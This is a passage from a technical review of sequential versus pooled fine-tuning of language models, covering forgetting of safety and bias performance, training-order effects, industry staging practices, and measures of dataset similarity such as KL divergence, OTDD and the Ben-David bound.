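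The three largest losses occurred where both datasets had a similar answer format: lettered options for BBQ after ARC or CommonsenseQA, and two-way choices for ToxiGenQA after CommonsenseQA 2. This suggests that the model carried over a way of answering from one dataset to the other. About half of the BBQ questions lack the information needed to answer them, so the correct option is that the answer is unknown. In ARC and CommonsenseQA, the correct option is always a definite answer. Accuracy on BBQ fell from about 98% to between 51% and 55%, roughly what a model would score if it got the answerable questions right and gave a definite answer to all the others.

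Much of the lost ability was probably still in the weights. When Ung and colleagues added a third stage with only 5% of the safety examples, about 110 of them, accuracy nearly returned to its earlier level.

Another explanation, proposed by Ung and colleagues, is that training on ToxiGenQA and BBQ ended at sharper minima than training on the capability datasets did, so later changes to the weights could do more damage. Curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in average forgetting, but the comparison covered only six datasets, and each curvature estimate used 50 examples.

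Forgetting also reduced accuracy more on examples about some groups of people than others. Ung and colleagues define biased forgetting as the accuracy lost on examples about one group minus the average loss. The largest value was 10.1 percentage points, on ToxiGenQA after fine-tuning on CommonsenseQA 2. Accuracy fell most on statements about Muslims whichever capability dataset came second, and statements about Jewish and Native American people were always among the five worst affected of 13 groups. On BBQ, questions about age and disability were always among the four worst affected of nine categories. The rankings were similar, though not identical, after different capability datasets, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain all of the differences between groups.

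### How the order of ordinary tasks affects safety

Accuracy on toxicity questions is not the same as refusing a dangerous request. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, extended Ung and colleagues' work by measuring how often a model complied with 240 harmful requests. They started with two models that had already been trained to follow instructions, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and fine-tuned them with LoRA on three harmless tasks: writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model finally complied with:

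| Training order | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 52.1 | 5.8 |
| Science, summaries, code | 57.9 | 19.6 |
| Summaries, science, code | 67.1 | 24.6 |
| Science, code, summaries | 62.5 | 27.9 |
| Code, science, summaries | 73.8 | 33.8 |
| Code, summaries, science | 76.2 | 43.3 |
| Summaries, code, science | 74.6 | 52.1 |

Every training order made both models less safe, but the size of the drop in safety varied by 18 percentage points for Mistral and 32.5 for Llama. Compliance was highest when science questions came last.

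A task's effect also depended on its position. Code training raised Llama's compliance by 24.6 pp when it came first, but lowered it by 2.5 pp and 14.2 pp in the two orders where it came last. Science training raised compliance by 4.6 pp when it came first, and by 12.9 pp and 21.7 pp when it came last. Adding up the effects of tasks tested separately would therefore not predict the result of a sequence.

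Order had little visible effect on scores for the three tasks themselves. The code score had a standard deviation of about one point across the orders, and average forgetting on earlier tasks was no more than 2.3 points. A developer who checked only those scores might conclude that order did not matter. The safety results, however, depend on an automated judge, whose errors Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not check by hand.

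### Order effects or chance?

Even if order has no effect, the best and worst of several runs will differ by chance. For six runs with normally distributed random variation, that gap averages about 2.5 standard deviations. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated one order with three seeds and found standard deviations of 1.3 pp for Mistral and 2.5 pp for Llama. Chance alone would therefore produce average gaps of about 3 pp and 6 pp between the best and worst of six orders, far less than the 18 pp and 32.5 pp they observed. With a second seed, Mistral's average compliance was again highest when science came last and lowest when code came last.

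Few of the other studies allow such a comparison. Ung and colleagues averaged three seeds, as did Wang, Liang and Peng, but their main tables don't show the variation between runs. Small differences in those tables, such as the 0.2 pp for CommonsenseQA and SaFeRDialogues, may be noise, and so may the 0.4 to 1.6 pp effects in Yang and colleagues' pairs. Chance would typically produce Yang and colleagues' 13 pp gap only if the standard deviation between seeds were about 5 pp. That seems high for an average over three tests, but no repeated runs rule it out. Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, used three seeds per order on identical examples and could detect effects of about 2 pp.

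*MedCL-Bench* (2026) trained models on biomedical tasks in eight orders and found that plain sequential fine-tuning was among the methods whose results varied most. Its confidence intervals come from resampling the orders, so they show how much the average depends on the orders chosen, but they don't separate the effect of order from that of the random seed.

Methods that reduce forgetting don't necessarily remove order effects. *TRACE* (2026) protects the weights that matter most for each task, but its average score on mathematics, medicine and code still ranged from 53.0 to 62.3 across six training orders on Llama-3-8B. *Mitigating Task-Order Sensitivity and Forgetting via Hierarchical Second-Order Consolidation* (Nag, Raghavan and Narayanan, 2026) reports a standard deviation of 5.6 across 120 orders for a strong replay method.

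Training order can change which method looks better, so a comparison that uses only one order could favour the wrong method. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B was trained in one order and then complied with 7.8% of harmful requests when training examples were chosen at random as a baseline, compared with 15.5% under a method that penalised changes to important weights. In another order, the figures were 15.5% for the random baseline and 12.8% for the penalty method.

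### Patterns across the studies

The most consistent pattern is asymmetry. Capability training damaged safety more than safety training damaged capability in all nine of Ung and colleagues' pairs. Training on mathematics after science lowered the model's science score by 12.9 pp, while training on science after mathematics did not lower its mathematics score. Chen and colleagues had found the same kind of asymmetry for code repair and translation in their CodeBERT chains. Forgetting can still be severe in both directions, as with GSM8K and Alpaca, so harm in one order does not establish that the reverse is safe.

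A recency effect, meaning an advantage for whatever the model learned last, is less dependable. It appears in Ung and colleagues' results, where safety was best preserved when safety training came second. It does not appear for mathematics and logic in Yang and colleagues' three-stage runs, or for chat in Cai and colleagues' Qwen experiments, where the chat score was higher when chat came first. A skill benefits from being trained last only when forgetting outweighs negative transfer.

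No single order was best across the studies. Both reinforcement learning studies included mathematics, but its better position depended on the other dataset. Yang and colleagues got better results when mathematics came before science, and Cai and colleagues when it came after chat.

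## When does training in sequence beat pooling the data, and when does it lose?

Pooling is usually better when a developer has all the data and every dataset matters. Training in sequence can win when one dataset is much smaller than the others, or when the developer cares mainly about the last one. For example, in Yang and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs on mathematics, science and logic, pooling had a higher average score than any order, but the best order did better on mathematics. Which method works better also depends on whether the datasets conflict, whether the developer still has the old data, and how the two runs divide the training budget.

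### One target or the average

Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) made an early controlled comparison in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned LLaMA models of three sizes on school mathematics, programming and general chat. In the sequential runs, they trained on code, then mathematics, then chat, which they put last because they considered it the most important. They also tried a two-stage scheme, training first on pooled code and mathematics, then on the chat data with 1/256 of the code and mathematics examples mixed in. The mathematics and code scores are percentages of problems solved, and GPT-4 graded the chat answers from 1 to 10.

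| Model | Training | Mathematics | Code | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Each dataset alone | 49.1 | 18.4 | 5.88 |
| 7B | Pooled | 47.5 | 14.6 | 5.76 |
| 7B | Sequence | 31.4 | 15.9 | 5.72 |
| 7B | Two-stage scheme | 41.9 | 17.7 | 6.08 |
| 13B | Each dataset alone | 51.4 | 17.1 | 6.13 |
| 13B | Pooled | 50.9 | 19.5 | 5.73 |
| 13B | Sequence | 39.1 | 20.1 | 5.93 |
| 13B | Two-stage scheme | 46.5 | 19.5 | 6.03 |
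| 33B | Each dataset alone | 57.9 | 26.8 | 6.63 |
| 33B | Pooled | 56.7 | 18.9 | 6.07 |
| 33B | Sequence | 47.3 | 24.8 | 6.73 |
| 33B | Two-stage scheme | 56.4 | 25.0 | 6.73 |

Pooling the data beat training in sequence at mathematics in all three models, by 9 to 16 points. Training in sequence did better at chat in the two larger models and at code in all three, although in the two smaller models it led at code by only one or two of the test's 164 problems.

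The models learned code first, so they had the most time to forget it. They probably retained it because the chat dataset, used last, included conversations about programming. In the 13B model, chat data alone gave a code score of 16.4, almost as high as the 17.1 from the code dataset. In the 33B model, the two scores were 24.3 and 26.8. The last stage therefore still taught code, but far less mathematics.

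The two-stage scheme retained much more mathematics than the plain sequence. It was better than pooling at chat in every model, and at least as good at code. Pooling stayed ahead only in mathematics, by 5.6 points in the smallest model and 0.3 in the largest. Chat scores fell as the share of the specialised data added to the last stage rose from a quarter to the whole.

In *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?*, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) found a much larger advantage for pooling. They trained Qwen3-8B on four customer-support tasks in this order: recognising what a customer wants, answering questions, summarising conversations and replying as a chatbot. The first task is scored by the percentage of exactly correct answers, and the others by how many words the output shares with a reference answer.

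| Training | Intent | Questions | Summaries | Replies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 89.7 | 49.0 | 38.2 | 29.4 | 51.6 |
| Each task alone | 99.5 | 39.6 | 53.0 | 42.3 | 58.6 |
| Pooled | 97.7 | 39.8 | 52.6 | 42.1 | 58.1 |
| Sequence, all weights | 25.9 | 21.0 | 48.4 | 42.4 | 34.4 |
| Sequence, LoRA | 78.6 | 30.9 | 47.4 | 39.6 | 49.1 |

Training all the weights in sequence left the model an average of 17 points below where it was before fine-tuning. Part of the collapse in intent recognition may be a formatting failure, because each task requires different labelled fields in the answer and intent recognition is scored by exact match. Question answering got worse under every method. It had only 200 training examples, all simulated, whereas experts wrote the test questions.

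Training in sequence hurt performance on every task except the last. When Laskar and colleagues reversed the order, intent recognition came last and scored 98.9, while chatbot replies came first and fell to 27.4, below the model's score before any fine-tuning.

Training on the other tasks did not improve chatbot replies, which scored about 42 whether the model trained on that task alone, after the others or on all the tasks pooled. Laskar and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B on a second set of four tasks, built from real business calls. Its accuracy at identifying the purpose of a call was 57.5% when it trained on that task alone, 59.5% when the task came last and 61.5% when the data was pooled. The test had only 200 calls, so each two-point gap represents four calls.

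### Datasets of very different sizes

Pooling works less well when one dataset is much smaller than the other. In *Order Matters in the Presence of Dataset Imbalance for Multilingual Learning*, Choi, Xin and colleagues (2023) trained translation networks on 40.9 million English-French sentence pairs and 610,000 English-Romanian pairs. If a pool samples both in proportion to their size, only 1.5% of the examples are Romanian, and the network learns Romanian slowly. Raising that share to 40% means the network sees each Romanian example about 45 times for every pass over the French data. Eventually it overfits, meaning that it keeps improving on the Romanian examples it has seen while getting worse on new ones. The network still needs more training on French at that point, so stopping early to protect Romanian would leave French undertrained.

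Choi and colleagues avoided this by training on French alone for 400,000 steps and then on both languages for 50,000. They compared these two-stage runs with pooled runs of the same total length at many mixing ratios. The two-stage runs achieved combinations of French and Romanian performance that no pooled run matched, mainly because Romanian improved so much.

The gain came partly from a better starting point, because the network could already translate into French when training on Romanian began. It also came from the short second stage, which let Romanian take a large share of each batch without enough repetition to cause overfitting. The best share was 50% in the two-stage runs and 40% in the pooled runs. At those shares, the two-stage run used the equivalent of 25,000 batches of Romanian in total, and the pooled run used 180,000.

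Choi and colleagues also ruled out some simpler explanations. The second stage restarted the learning-rate schedule and reset the optimizer's memory, but giving pooled runs the same restart did not produce the gain. Stronger dropout, a standard way of reducing overfitting, did not produce it either. The second stage had to include some French. When the network trained only on Romanian in that stage, it forgot French and ended up worse at Romanian.

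The scheme also worked for French and Hindi, although those languages are less closely related than French and Romanian. It brought no benefit for French and Chinese, which had 26 million sentence pairs. With that much data, the network didn't overfit on either language, and its performance on each depended on how much of that language's data it had seen. Training on English first again helped the languages with less data in a test with a 13-billion-parameter model and five languages, where the English dataset was almost 17,000 times larger than the smallest one.

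These networks began with random weights, so they had to learn translation from scratch in the first stage. A pretrained language model already has a good starting point, so the gain from the first stage may be smaller in fine-tuning. Repeating a small dataset too often can cause overfitting whether or not the model is pretrained.

### Datasets that conflict

The amount of data affects whether pooling helps or harms. Dong and colleagues found that pooled training generally gave better results than training on one dataset alone when they used only 1/256 of each dataset, but usually gave worse results when they used the full datasets. In the 7B model, the change came between 1/64 and 1/16 of the data. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern in code repair.

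Even with full datasets, pooling often lowers performance only slightly in supervised fine-tuning. Across the 13 models that Laskar and colleagues tested, separate models for each task beat a pooled one by 1.2 points on average on the public tasks. On the business calls, the gap was within 2.5 points in either direction for 12 of the 13. The pooled Qwen3-1.7B was the exception, scoring 6.5 points worse, mostly because it classified call outcomes with 54.6% accuracy, compared with 76.2% when trained separately. Nearly all its answers were valid categories, so its errors came mostly from choosing the wrong category rather than from formatting.

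Pooled reinforcement learning can produce larger conflicts. In *One Step, One Lead* (2026), training Qwen3-30B-A3B on four subjects together raised its mathematics score from 53.1 to 56.3 and its chat score from 63.9 to 69.0, but lowered its code score from 33.1 to 26.0. The average over the four subjects rose only from 42.8 to 43.0. Gradient surgery, the method that Cai and colleagues used on mathematics and chat, raised the average to 45.6. *RM-OPD* (2026) also reports that pooled reinforcement learning consistently falls short in models that learn to judge other models' answers, and attributes this partly to opposing gradients.

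Even if a model trained on pooled data does worse than models trained on single subjects, training in sequence may not do better. If two datasets need incompatible outputs for similar inputs, no training order can satisfy both. In the one-weight model, training in sequence ended with a higher total loss than the best compromise.

Separate models avoid the conflict, but they require a way to send each request to the right model. Sending a request to the wrong one can greatly reduce performance. The Qwen3-8B model that Laskar and colleagues trained only on chatbot replies scored 18.1 on answering questions and 14.4 on summaries, compared with 49.0 and 38.2 before that training.

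### When the old data are gone

Developers cannot pool data they no longer have. A company may have deleted its old customer records, or may be fine-tuning a downloaded model whose original training data was never public. Even with all the data, retraining on everything after each addition becomes expensive. With T datasets of equal size that arrive one at a time, full retraining processes

1 + 2 + … + T = T(T + 1)/2

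datasets in total, while sequential training processes T. For ten datasets, that is 55 against 10.

When retraining on the pooled data is not feasible, Laskar and colleagues recommend sequential LoRA over sequential training of all the weights. Sequential LoRA is still an imperfect substitute for pooling. On the first set of tasks, its average score was slightly below the untouched model's. On the business calls, it averaged 64.6, compared with 48.9 for the untouched model and 69.8 for pooled LoRA training.

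Another option is to train a separate model on the new task and then average its weights with those of the original model:

θ_merged = αθ_tuned + (1 − α)θ_original.

With α = 0.5, this made every model that Laskar and colleagues tested more reliable on tasks outside its specialty. In models with at least four billion parameters, average scores on other tasks rose by 7 to 16 points, while the average on the trained tasks fell by at most 2.6. The smallest model lost 9.6 points on the business-call tasks it had been trained on. Merging several specialists into one model worked less well than pooled training, and adding a fourth specialist to three did not improve the average.

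### Matching the budgets

Two runs with the same number of steps can give a dataset very different amounts of training. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026) compares pooled reinforcement learning on five domains with separate training on each. Instruction following made up 19% of the pooled data, so 100 pooled steps contained about as many instruction-following prompts as 19 steps of separate training. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, the pooled model scored 9.2 points lower than the separately trained one at four billion parameters and 4.9 points lower at eight billion. The paper attributes this to the small share of instruction-following data and to a lack of positive transfer from the other four domains. It therefore plots progress separately against training steps and against the number of prompts from each domain.

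The same problem affects comparisons between sequential and pooled training. If a model trains for 100 steps on each of five domains in sequence, the pooled run needs 500 steps to give each domain the same number of prompts. A pooled run of only 100 steps would make sequential training look better than it is.

In reinforcement learning, the mix of domains a model trains on can differ from the planned mix. Generating and checking answers takes much longer in some domains than others. Many systems also discard prompts whose answers are all correct or all incorrect, since the model learns nothing from them. Suppose one domain finishes ten prompts a minute and 50% are usable, while another finishes one prompt a minute and 20% are usable. If the trainer uses prompts in the order they arrive, about 96% of the training will come from the faster domain. *MintAct* (2026), which describes an agent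 that operates computers and other devices, fixes this with a quota for each domain in every update. Workers on the faster domains pause until the slower ones catch up.

### NVIDIA's stages and MiniMax's mixtures

These practical difficulties are one reason some developers at NVIDIA trained on one domain at a time. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nemotron-Cascade* that a program can check a mathematics answer almost at once, while checking code means running it against many tests. With separate stages, mathematics training isn't held up by the slower code checks, and each domain can have its own settings, such as the maximum length of an answer.

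Wang, Lee and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning in stages resists forgetting, and they give four reasons. The model trains on its own answers, so old behaviours that still earn rewards keep appearing. Rewards in different domains mostly favour the same qualities, such as accuracy and brevity. The researchers also avoided using similar prompts in different stages, and they trained general skills before specialised ones.

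The first stage was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's preferences scores each answer. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's scores at each stage. The tests cover chat (ArenaHard), precise instructions (IFEval), competition mathematics (AIME 2025), competitive programming (LiveCodeBench v6) and repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified).

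| After training on | Chat | Instructions | Mathematics | Programming | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised data | 70.0 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 56.7 | 26.1 |
| Human feedback | 90.1 | 50.1 | 75.0 | 67.2 | 28.2 |
| Instructions | 88.0 | 90.4 | 75.2 | 66.7 | 28.3 |
| Mathematics | 87.0 | 92.1 | 81.9 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| Programming | 87.8 | 90.7 | 80.5 | 71.5 | 31.6 |
| Software repair | 87.9 | 90.2 | 80.1 | 71.1 | 37.2 |

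RLHF raised the programming score by 10.5 points without using any programming prompts, probably because it made the model less wordy and repetitive. But it lowered the instruction score by more than 20 points. The next stage reversed that loss, and none of the three stages after it lowered any score in the table by more than 1.4 points. Wang, Lee and colleagues tried putting the instruction stage before RLHF and got much worse results.

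The table supports the claim that later stages did little damage, but it doesn't compare training in sequence with pooling the data. The model had also trained on all these subjects together during supervised fine-tuning, so each reinforcement learning stage refined an ability the model already had. Such a model may forget less than one that first meets each subject in its own stage.

MiniMax, a Chinese developer, argues against training in sequence. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) states that sequential stages cause "negative transfer", by which it means forgetting. MiniMax therefore mixes reasoning, coding, general tasks and agent tasks (using tools over many steps) throughout reinforcement learning. The paper gives no scores from a sequential run to support this argument, so the claim reflects MiniMax's experience more than evidence.

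MiniMax still trains in an order, with more reasoning and general data in the early stages and more coding and agent tasks in the later ones. Wang, Lee and colleagues also moved from general to specialised skills. The main difference is that MiniMax never drops a domain entirely. Dong and colleagues similarly kept a little mathematics and code in their last stage.

NVIDIA's developers have not agreed on one method. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) announced a switch from separate stages to training on all tasks at once. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), this gave steady gains on every benchmark, while training on a single environment (a set of tasks with its own way of scoring answers) often did damage elsewhere that could not be recovered. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports the same contrast with 21 environments. These results are evidence against training on one environment and stopping there.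 They are weaker evidence against a planned sequence, where a later stage may repair the damage, as the instruction stage did in Nemotron-Cascade.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) moved partway towards pooling in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, the successor to Nemotron-Cascade. They write that a well-designed sequence greatly reduces forgetting, but that abilities still drift as the number of environments grows. They pool science questions, tool use and structured output in one stage, because these did not interfere with one another and their responses took similar time to generate and check. They also added a stage in which the model learns from its own strongest earlier checkpoints. The checkpoint they chose for mathematics came from before any reinforcement learning, which suggests the first stages had not improved mathematics and may have harmed it.

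They also reversed the order of the first two skills, putting instruction training before RLHF. In the new setup, RLHF hardly affected instruction following, while instruction training could still harm chat. The supervised data, the reward model and the environments had all changed, so the earlier finding about order did not carry over even within one company's series of models.

NVIDIA has continued to pool domains in its main Nemotron line. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single training stage covering all available environments with automatically checkable answers, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) adds human-feedback training to the same stage. MiniMax has since described mixing modalities from the first step of training M3, its next model, but this is about kinds of input rather than the order of reinforcement learning domains.

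The two companies' claims conflict less than they seem to. MiniMax warns that later stages erode earlier skills, and Nemotron-Cascade's 20-point drop after RLHF is an example. Wang, Lee and colleagues claim that a carefully chosen order keeps such losses rare and repairable, and their scores support this for five stages. The companies mainly disagree about which approach produces the better final model from the same data and compute.

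The closest to a direct test compares Nemotron-Cascade 2 with Nemotron 3 Nano, which started from the same pretrained model. Nemotron-Cascade 2, which was trained mostly in stages, scored higher on nearly every benchmark, including 87.2 against 68.3 on LiveCodeBench and 82.9 against 71.5 on IFBench. Yang, Liu and colleagues credit their reinforcement learning and the added checkpoint-based stage. But the two models also had different supervised data, and Nemotron-Cascade 2 was already strong at mathematics before reinforcement learning began, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the lead came from training in sequence.

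## How can the similarity of two datasets be measured?

Training a model in several orders, along with pooled and single-dataset runs for comparison, takes a lot of compute. A developer could skip many of those runs if the similarity of two datasets predicted whether one would help or harm the other. But two datasets can share a vocabulary and a subject and still need different answers, so how similar they appear depends on what a measure compares. Some measures use only the inputs, some also use the labels (the desired outputs), and others use a model's response to the data.

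### Measures that use only the inputs

The simplest measure is vocabulary overlap. If V_A and V_B are the sets of distinct words in two datasets, their Jaccard similarity is

J = |V_A ∩ V_B| / |V_A ∪ V_B|,

the number of words found in both datasets divided by the number found in either. Datasets with 10,000 and 8,000 distinct words, 6,000 of them shared, have 12,000 words between them and a similarity of 0.5. The calculation takes one pass over the text. It gives a rare word as much weight as a common one, though, and treats synonyms and translations as unrelated words.

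Low vocabulary overlap between two datasets can help rule out shared words as the reason a model trained on one works on the other. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) describes a classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to recognise descriptions of unsound methods. The classifier beat chance in domains it had not trained on, and shared words were unlikely to be the reason, because vocabulary overlap between pairs of domains was only 9% to 17%.

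Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence takes word frequencies into account. If p(w) and q(w) are the frequencies of word w in A and B, then

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(w) log(p(w)/q(w)).

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is zero when all the word frequencies match, and it depends on direction. For example, if two words each make up 50% of dataset A but 90% and 10% of dataset B, the divergence is 0.51 from A to B and 0.37 from B to A. If a word occurs in A but never in B, the divergence from A to B is infinite. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each dataset's word frequencies with the average of the two. In *Domain Divergences*, a survey of such measures for text, Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020) note that word-frequency measures take little compute but rely on sparse counts.

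Comparing the average embedding vectors of two datasets, as Aggarwal and colleagues did, is cheap but hides the variety within each one. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) also uses a nearest-neighbour measure, which finds the closest source example for each target example and averages the similarities:

NN(T,S) = (1/|T|) Σ max e(x)·e(z),

where x runs over the target T, the maximum is over examples z in the source S, and e(x) is an embedding of length 1. The measure is directed. If a large source contains every target example, NN(T,S) is 1, but NN(S,T) is lower because many source examples have no exact match in the target. Embeddings of problem statements can also miss the method needed to solve them. In the paper's tests, sources on the target's topic scored 0.739, while sources that shared its reasoning approach scored only 0.705.

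Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the averages of many features at once. If φ(x) lists the features of an input, then

MMD² = ‖average of φ(x) over A − average of φ(x) over B‖².

The MMD depends on which features are compared. Suppose half the inputs in A are −1 and half are +1, while every input in B is 0. With x as the only feature, both averages are 0, so the MMD is zero. Adding x² as a feature reveals the difference, because its average is 1 in A and 0 in B. A kernel function can compare inputs on a vast number of features without listing them, but the standard calculation compares every pair of examples. For two datasets of 100,000 examples, that is about 20 billion pairs. Kashyap and colleagues mention CORAL, which compares covariances, as a way to avoid this computation.

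Earth mover's distance is the least work needed to turn one collection of points into another. If f_ij is the share of the data moved from point i to point j, and d_ij is the distance between them, the total work is

Σ f_ij d_ij,

and the distance is the smallest total that any plan can achieve. If 80% of the data can stay in place and 20% must move a distance of 10, it is 2. The cost of an exact solution grows with about the cube of the number of points, so doubling both datasets takes about eight times as long.

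Cui, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Fine-Grained Categorization and Domain-Specific Transfer Learning*, made the distance between image datasets practical to compute by replacing each category with its average embedding. This reduced one dataset of about 665,000 training images to 5,089 points. They then converted the distance d into a similarity, e^(−0.01d). Averaging hides variation within a category, and their measure also ignores dataset size, which can affect transfer.

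The proxy A-distance measures how easily a classifier can tell two datasets apart. One takes equally many inputs from each, trains a classifier to identify which dataset an input came from, and measures its error ε, preferably on inputs held out from training:

proxy A-distance = 2(1 − 2ε).

An error of 5% gives a distance of 2(1 − 0.10) = 1.8, so the datasets are easy to separate. An error of 45% gives 2(1 − 0.90) = 0.2, so they are nearly indistinguishable. The two samples should be the same size, because if 90% of the inputs came from A, always answering "A" would give an error of 10% and a distance of 1.6, even if the two datasets had identical distributions.

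Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2006), in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, obtained values close to both of these examples from a single pair of datasets, financial news and biomedical abstracts, using half a million words of each. The distance was 1.796 when they used about 3 million features of each word and its context, and 0.223 when they used 200 random combinations of those features. The random combinations discarded information that distinguished the domains, but also information needed to label words by grammatical role. A classifier trained on financial news mislabelled 25.3% of biomedical words with the original features and 56.1% with the random combinations.

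A low proxy A-distance can mean that the features are too poor to separate the datasets. A high one can reflect a superficial difference. If every prompt in one dataset began with the same phrase, for example, a classifier could separate the datasets perfectly even if they covered the same subject. The result also depends on the classifier. The measure is only a proxy because finding the linear classifier with the lowest error is computationally intractable in general.

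### The Ben-David bound

Distances between inputs have a theoretical link to errors on the target. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider classifiers that choose between two labels. Suppose a classifier h, from some class H such as all linear classifiers, learns from the source and then labels the target without further training. Its target error satisfies

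ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S,T) + λ.

Here ε_S(h) is the source error of h, d(S,T) is a distance between the inputs, and λ is the joint error, the smallest sum of source and target errors that any single classifier in H can achieve. The distance is closely related to the A-distance. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and d(S,T) is twice the largest difference between these fractions for any pair. Estimating d(S,T) from samples adds another term to the bound, which shrinks as the samples grow.

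The proof uses the classifier h* that has the smallest joint error:

1. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree.
2. They disagree on the target at most ½d(S,T) more often than on the source.
3. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

Adding the errors from these steps gives the bound. With a source error of 5%, a distance of 0.2 and a joint error of 4%, the target error is at most 5% + 10% + 4% = 19%. With a distance of 1.8, the middle term alone is 90%, so the bound guarantees almost nothing, although the classifier might still do well.

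A developer can estimate the source error from labelled source data and the distance from unlabelled inputs, but λ also depends on the target's labels. Without those labels, the developer can't measure λ and has to assume it is small. If λ is large, no classifier in H does well on both datasets, however similar their inputs are. Even with target labels, finding the best joint classifier may be impractical, but the sum of the errors on the two datasets of any model from H trained on both gives an upper limit on λ.

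The bound also leaves out the second stage of sequential fine-tuning, in which the model trains on the target, so it cannot show whether training on the source first would be better or worse than training on the target alone.

### Identical inputs with opposite labels

Suppose datasets A and B contain the same 1,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative. In A, the correct answer is "yes" for positive reviews and "no" for negative ones. In B, the answers are reversed. Each prompt contains only the review, so it doesn't indicate which answer is correct.

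These datasets are identical by input-only measures. Their vocabulary overlap is 1, and their KL divergence, MMD and earth mover's distance are all zero. The A-distance is also zero, because a classifier trained to tell them apart would do no better than chance. Yet a model that gets every answer right in A gets every answer wrong in B. In the Ben-David bound, only λ reflects this conflict. It equals 1 because any answer that is right in one dataset is wrong in the other. If the prompts also included a question, "Is this praise?" in A and "Is this a complaint?" in B, the inputs would differ and one model could learn both datasets.

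*Quantifying Data Similarity Using Cross Learning* (Sun, Zhang and Watkins, 2026) varied the relationship between inputs and labels in five of its seven simulation settings while keeping the distribution of inputs fixed. KL divergence and earth mover's distance stayed constant in all five.

### Measures that use inputs and labels

Alvarez-Melis and Fusi (2020), in *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport*, extended earth mover's distance to labelled datasets. Their optimal transport dataset distance (OTDD) treats each label as the cloud of inputs that carry it. In one common version, the cost of moving an example with input x and label y to one with input x′ and label y′ is

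√(d(x,x′)² + W(y,y′)²),

where d(x,x′) is the distance between the two inputs, and W(y,y′) is an earth mover's distance, calculated with squared distances, between the two labels' clouds. The OTDD is the lowest average cost of moving one whole dataset onto the other. It requires no training, although text needs an existing embedding model, and it works even when the two sets of labels have nothing in common.

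For example, datasets A and B might contain the same four reviews, placed at the corners of a square with coordinates of +1 or −1. The horizontal coordinate separates praise from complaints, and the vertical one separates comedies from dramas. If A labels the reviews by opinion and B by genre, every label in A is a distance of 2 from every label in B. The best transport plan leaves each review in place, so the OTDD is 2. Measures that compare only the inputs would give zero because the reviews are identical.

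But if both datasets label opinion and only the answers are swapped, the OTDD is also zero. "Yes" in A and "no" in B have exactly the same cloud of reviews, so the method matches them at zero distance. *Dataset Dynamics via Gradient Flows in Probability Space* (2020) describes the ability to compare labels with no known correspondence, such as digits and letters, as the main appeal of OTDD. The same ability makes it miss swapped labels. *What is the Right Notion of Distance between Predict-then-Optimize Tasks?* (2024) describes an alternative that uses a direct distance between labels where one exists, which would detect the swap.

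The omission matters less for a classifier with a new output layer, because it can easily learn which output goes with which label. A language model that answers in words has to reverse the answers it has just learned.

The exact OTDD is very slow, because every pair of labels needs its own transport calculation. In the worst case, its cost grows with n⁵ log n for n examples. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi's faster version describes each cloud by its mean μ and covariance Σ, as if it were Gaussian. The distance between two labels is then

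W² = ‖μ − μ′‖² + tr(Σ + Σ′ − 2(Σ^½ Σ′ Σ^½)^½),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This version cannot distinguish clouds that have the same mean and covariance but different shapes. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) passes on the advice to check whether the Gaussian assumption is realistic before relying on the result. *Busemann Functions in the Wasserstein Space* (2025) still calls the approximation quite costly, and *Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) proposes a faster variant that projects the data onto lines, where transport is much easier to calculate.

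OTDD is also poorly suited to open-ended answers. If every answer in a dataset is unique, each label is represented by a single input, so the labels add no information.

Sun and colleagues' Cross-Learning Score (CLS) compares what models learn from each dataset. It starts with the extra error from using a source-trained model on the target:

Δ(S→T) = target error of the source model − target error of the target model.

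The score averages this with the same quantity in the other direction:

CLS = ½(Δ(S→T) + Δ(T→S)).

For the reviews with opposite answers, each model is always right on its own dataset and always wrong on the other, so the CLS is 1. In the invented example of contract and tax law, the model trained on contracts scored 35% on tax questions, while the tax model scored 75%. On contract questions, the tax model scored 38% and the contract model scored 80%. The two gaps are 0.40 and 0.42, so the CLS is 0.41.

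For simple linear classifiers with noise-free labels and inputs that vary equally in all directions, the CLS equals the angle between the two labelling rules divided by 180°, so a right angle gives 0.5. The angle between tasks in Evron and colleagues' theory is a different quantity that depends only on the inputs.

Sun and colleagues estimate errors with cross-validation, which holds out a different part of each dataset in turn so that no model is tested on its own training data. With five parts, the score requires 12 training runs, because each dataset needs five runs for cross-validation and one on all its data. They also suggest combining several kinds of model, which multiplies the number of runs. A developer who has already fine-tuned a model on each dataset can get a rougher estimate by testing each model on the other dataset's test set.

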